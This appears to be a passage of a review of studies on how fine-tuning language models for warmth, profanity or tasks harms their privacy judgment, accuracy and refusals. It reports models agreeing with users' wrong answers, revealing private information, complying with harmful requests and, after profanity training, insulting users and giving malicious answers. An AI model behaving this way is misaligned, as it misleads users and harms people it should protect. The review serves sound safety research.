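A model can also reveal private information that was never in its training data. An assistant with access to someone's files has to judge what it may mention, and to whom. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment in 493 scenarios. After fine-tuning on conversations about emotional situations, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 24.3% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 20.4%. Customer support conversations lowered accuracy by 17.1% and 18.9% respectively, while school maths problems made almost no difference.

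Scores on a test of refusing harmful tasks changed by at most 2%, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the problem. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of these models, but Goel and colleagues included Llama 3 8B in a related experiment. They trained six models on 3,000 office tasks with two sets of replies. In one, the assistant used any personal information that seemed relevant. In the other, it asked first. Accuracy fell by 70.2% on average with the first set and by less than 1.5% with the second, so the damage to the models' judgment depended on the behavior shown in the replies rather than on fine-tuning itself.

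### Warmth and wrong answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training a chatbot to sound like a caring friend, as many developers want to do, can make it less accurate. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the facts, then trained five models on the rewrites. The smallest was Llama 3.1 8B, and the others ranged from Mistral Small to GPT-4o.

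The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30.

When the user sounded sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with users' mistakes is called sycophancy.

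To check whether any fine-tuning would have increased errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals, and one did better. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 7.0 points. Prompting for warmth had similar effects, but they were smaller and less consistent.

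The evidence is weaker for small models. The comparison with cold models included only the 32B and 70B models and GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model whose score on a test of general knowledge fell, by 8.6 points, so some of its extra mistakes may come from a general loss of ability during training rather than from warmth.

It is also unclear which part of a warm voice causes the mistakes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the rewriting instructions. They call for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, but also for contractions and a relaxed style, as if talking to a trusted friend. Validation seems much more likely than contractions to make a model agree that London is in France, but the experiment didn't test their effects separately. A casual voice that isn't especially comforting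 might not reduce accuracy at all.

### Warmth without the loss of safety

The warm models in that study refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, got less reassuring results with four models of 3B to 8B parameters. After training on emotional conversations from the EmpatheticDialogues dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B failed to refuse 75% of harmful requests, up from 40%. The rate rose from 60% to 88% for Mistral 7B and from 37% to 59% for SmolLM3 3B.

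The training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times as high as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their open models, and Qi and colleagues found that high learning rates do more damage. Ibrahim and colleagues also deliberately included refusals in their training data, while EmpatheticDialogues does not include them.

Cheung and Yang then tried to keep the warmth and avoid the damage by changing the data. They rewrote the users' messages to be sceptical and blunt, and the assistant's replies to be warm but calming. A warm assistant nearly always goes along with the user in ordinary supportive conversations, but in the new ones it stays friendly with someone difficult. The new conversations contain no labels for harmful content or examples of dangerous requests.

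All four models refused more often after this training than before it. They also refused more often than models trained on the same conversations with only a warmer assistant. After correction for multiple comparisons, that difference was significant on both safety tests only for Llama 3.1 8B, and on neither test for Qwen. In a second comparison, which used conversations about mental health, every model improved significantly on at least one of the two tests.

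Llama's large improvement is weak evidence that the safer data preserves safety, because Llama complied with 94% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning and had almost no safety to lose. The safer data increased warmth in Llama and Mistral only about half as much as ordinary warmth training did, but in Qwen and SmolLM3 it increased warmth at least as much.

Cheung and Yang's method of counting refusals is another weakness. A program treated a reply as unsafe unless it contained a typical refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This is risky in a study of style because training can change how a model words a refusal without changing whether it refuses. A calming assistant probably says "I'm sorry" often, which would favour the new data. The study also didn't measure sycophancy, so it shows a way to reduce the loss of safety but not the loss of accuracy.

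### Does a new voice bring a new character?

Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They call this emergent misalignment. If a change in style had the same effect, every project that trains a rude or vulgar character would run this risk.

One researcher tested this with profanity. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write about random Wikipedia topics, then had another model add swearing to the answers without changing the facts. Two models checked the results and rejected any that were hostile or otherwise objectionable, which left about 2,000 examples. The researcher then fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these examples and another on the original answers, and asked both copies open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for.

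Besides swearing, the model insulted users, talked about its own desires and, when asked about ruling the world, proposed radical policies. Its answers were also less coherent. The researcher read the 75 answers that an automatic judge had rated worst and found ten clearly malicious and two selfish. The comparison model produced no malicious answers. The researcher interprets this as the model taking on the character of someone who swears a lot, rather than becoming generally malicious.

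This evidence is suggestive but weak. It comes from an informal experiment on one model, and the person who designed it also labelled the answers, with relatives checking ten of the labels. The ten malicious answers came from the worst-rated group, so malicious answers must have been less common overall. The automatic judge also marked down harmless answers for swearing, even after the researcher told it not to, so its scores alone would have greatly overstated the harm.

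The result illustrates how hard it is to train style alone. People who swear at strangers also tend to differ from encyclopedia writers in other ways, and a model trained on a lot of human writing has probably learned those associations. The insults might be welcome in a foul-mouthed game character, but they would be an unwanted side effect in an assistant that only needs to sound less stiff.

### Can a different training method avoid the costs?

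The studies of warmth and privacy suggest that changing the examples can help. Another option is to keep the examples and change what training optimises. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives on five instruct models of 2B to 9B, all with LoRA:

- ordinary SFT
- DPO, with unsafe replies among the rejected answers
- SFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model
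- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each example
- inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model associates it with the request
- ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference for safe answers

The ORPO objective, as the paper gives it, is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

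Here $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second term gets smaller as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one, so minimising it keeps training the model to favour the better answer while it learns the task.

The choice of training objective made little difference to safety at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but with more training, unsafe output increased fastest under SFT and DPO. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 800,000 tokens of maths with ORPO, it produced unsafe output 8.7% of the time but solved only 60.0% of the maths problems. With inoculation prompting, it produced unsafe output at a similar rate, 9.3%, and solved 73.5% of the problems.

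The models also became more likely to endorse manipulative, narcissistic or callous statements in a personality test. This shift was clear at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting. It wasn't statistically significant with ORPO or the penalty.

The benefits for safety are less certain outside maths. Vennemeyer and colleagues' averages across training budgets put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe output between 10.8% and 12.4% for every objective on engineering, law and cybersecurity, with overlapping margins of error. Averaging could hide a difference at the largest budgets. But even on maths, the penalty had the highest average rate of unsafe output (11.5%, compared with 8.5% for SFT), which doesn't fit the paper's description of it as protective.

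None of these tasks involved learning a voice, and voice training may raise different problems. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits every change, including the change in style that the developer wants. SaRFT partly avoids this by applying the penalty only to risky examples. The training runs were also small, whereas UserLM trained on over a million examples. If the losses keep growing with the amount of training, these experiments may understate them for a model like UserLM.

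### Limiting how far a behaviour spreads

Training only some of a model's layers could also limit side effects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* on five instruct models with 7B to 14B parameters. They trained the models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. In separate runs, they did the same with sycophancy.

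When they trained all the layers, the rate on the new subject, $p_{\text{new}}$, depended on the rate on the trained subject, $p_{\text{trained}}$, in a regular way:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which makes the relationship a straight line by stretching percentages near 0 and 100. The slope $\beta$ describes how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For a given pair of subjects, models from different families mostly fell near the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank moved a model along the line without changing the slope much. When these changes made the behaviour spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned less of it.

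Training only the last three layers did change the slope. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. If $\alpha$ is −0.5 in both cases and a model gives unsafe advice on 90% of medical questions, it would also give unsafe advice on 62% of repair questions with the steeper slope and 49% with the shallower one. The shallower slope reduces unsafe repair advice only once the model has learned the behaviour well. At a medical rate of 10%, the repair rate would be 10% with the steeper slope and 16% with the shallower one.

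The method didn't work for sycophancy, which spread almost completely to new subjects whichever layers the researchers trained. This is discouraging for warm personas, because sycophancy is one of the main side effects of warmth training.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained bad behaviour on purpose, so their results don't show whether later-layer training would protect refusals while a model learns a harmless voice. A developer usually wants a voice to carry over to every subject, but training that confines unsafe advice to medicine might also confine a character's sarcasm to conversations like those in the training data.
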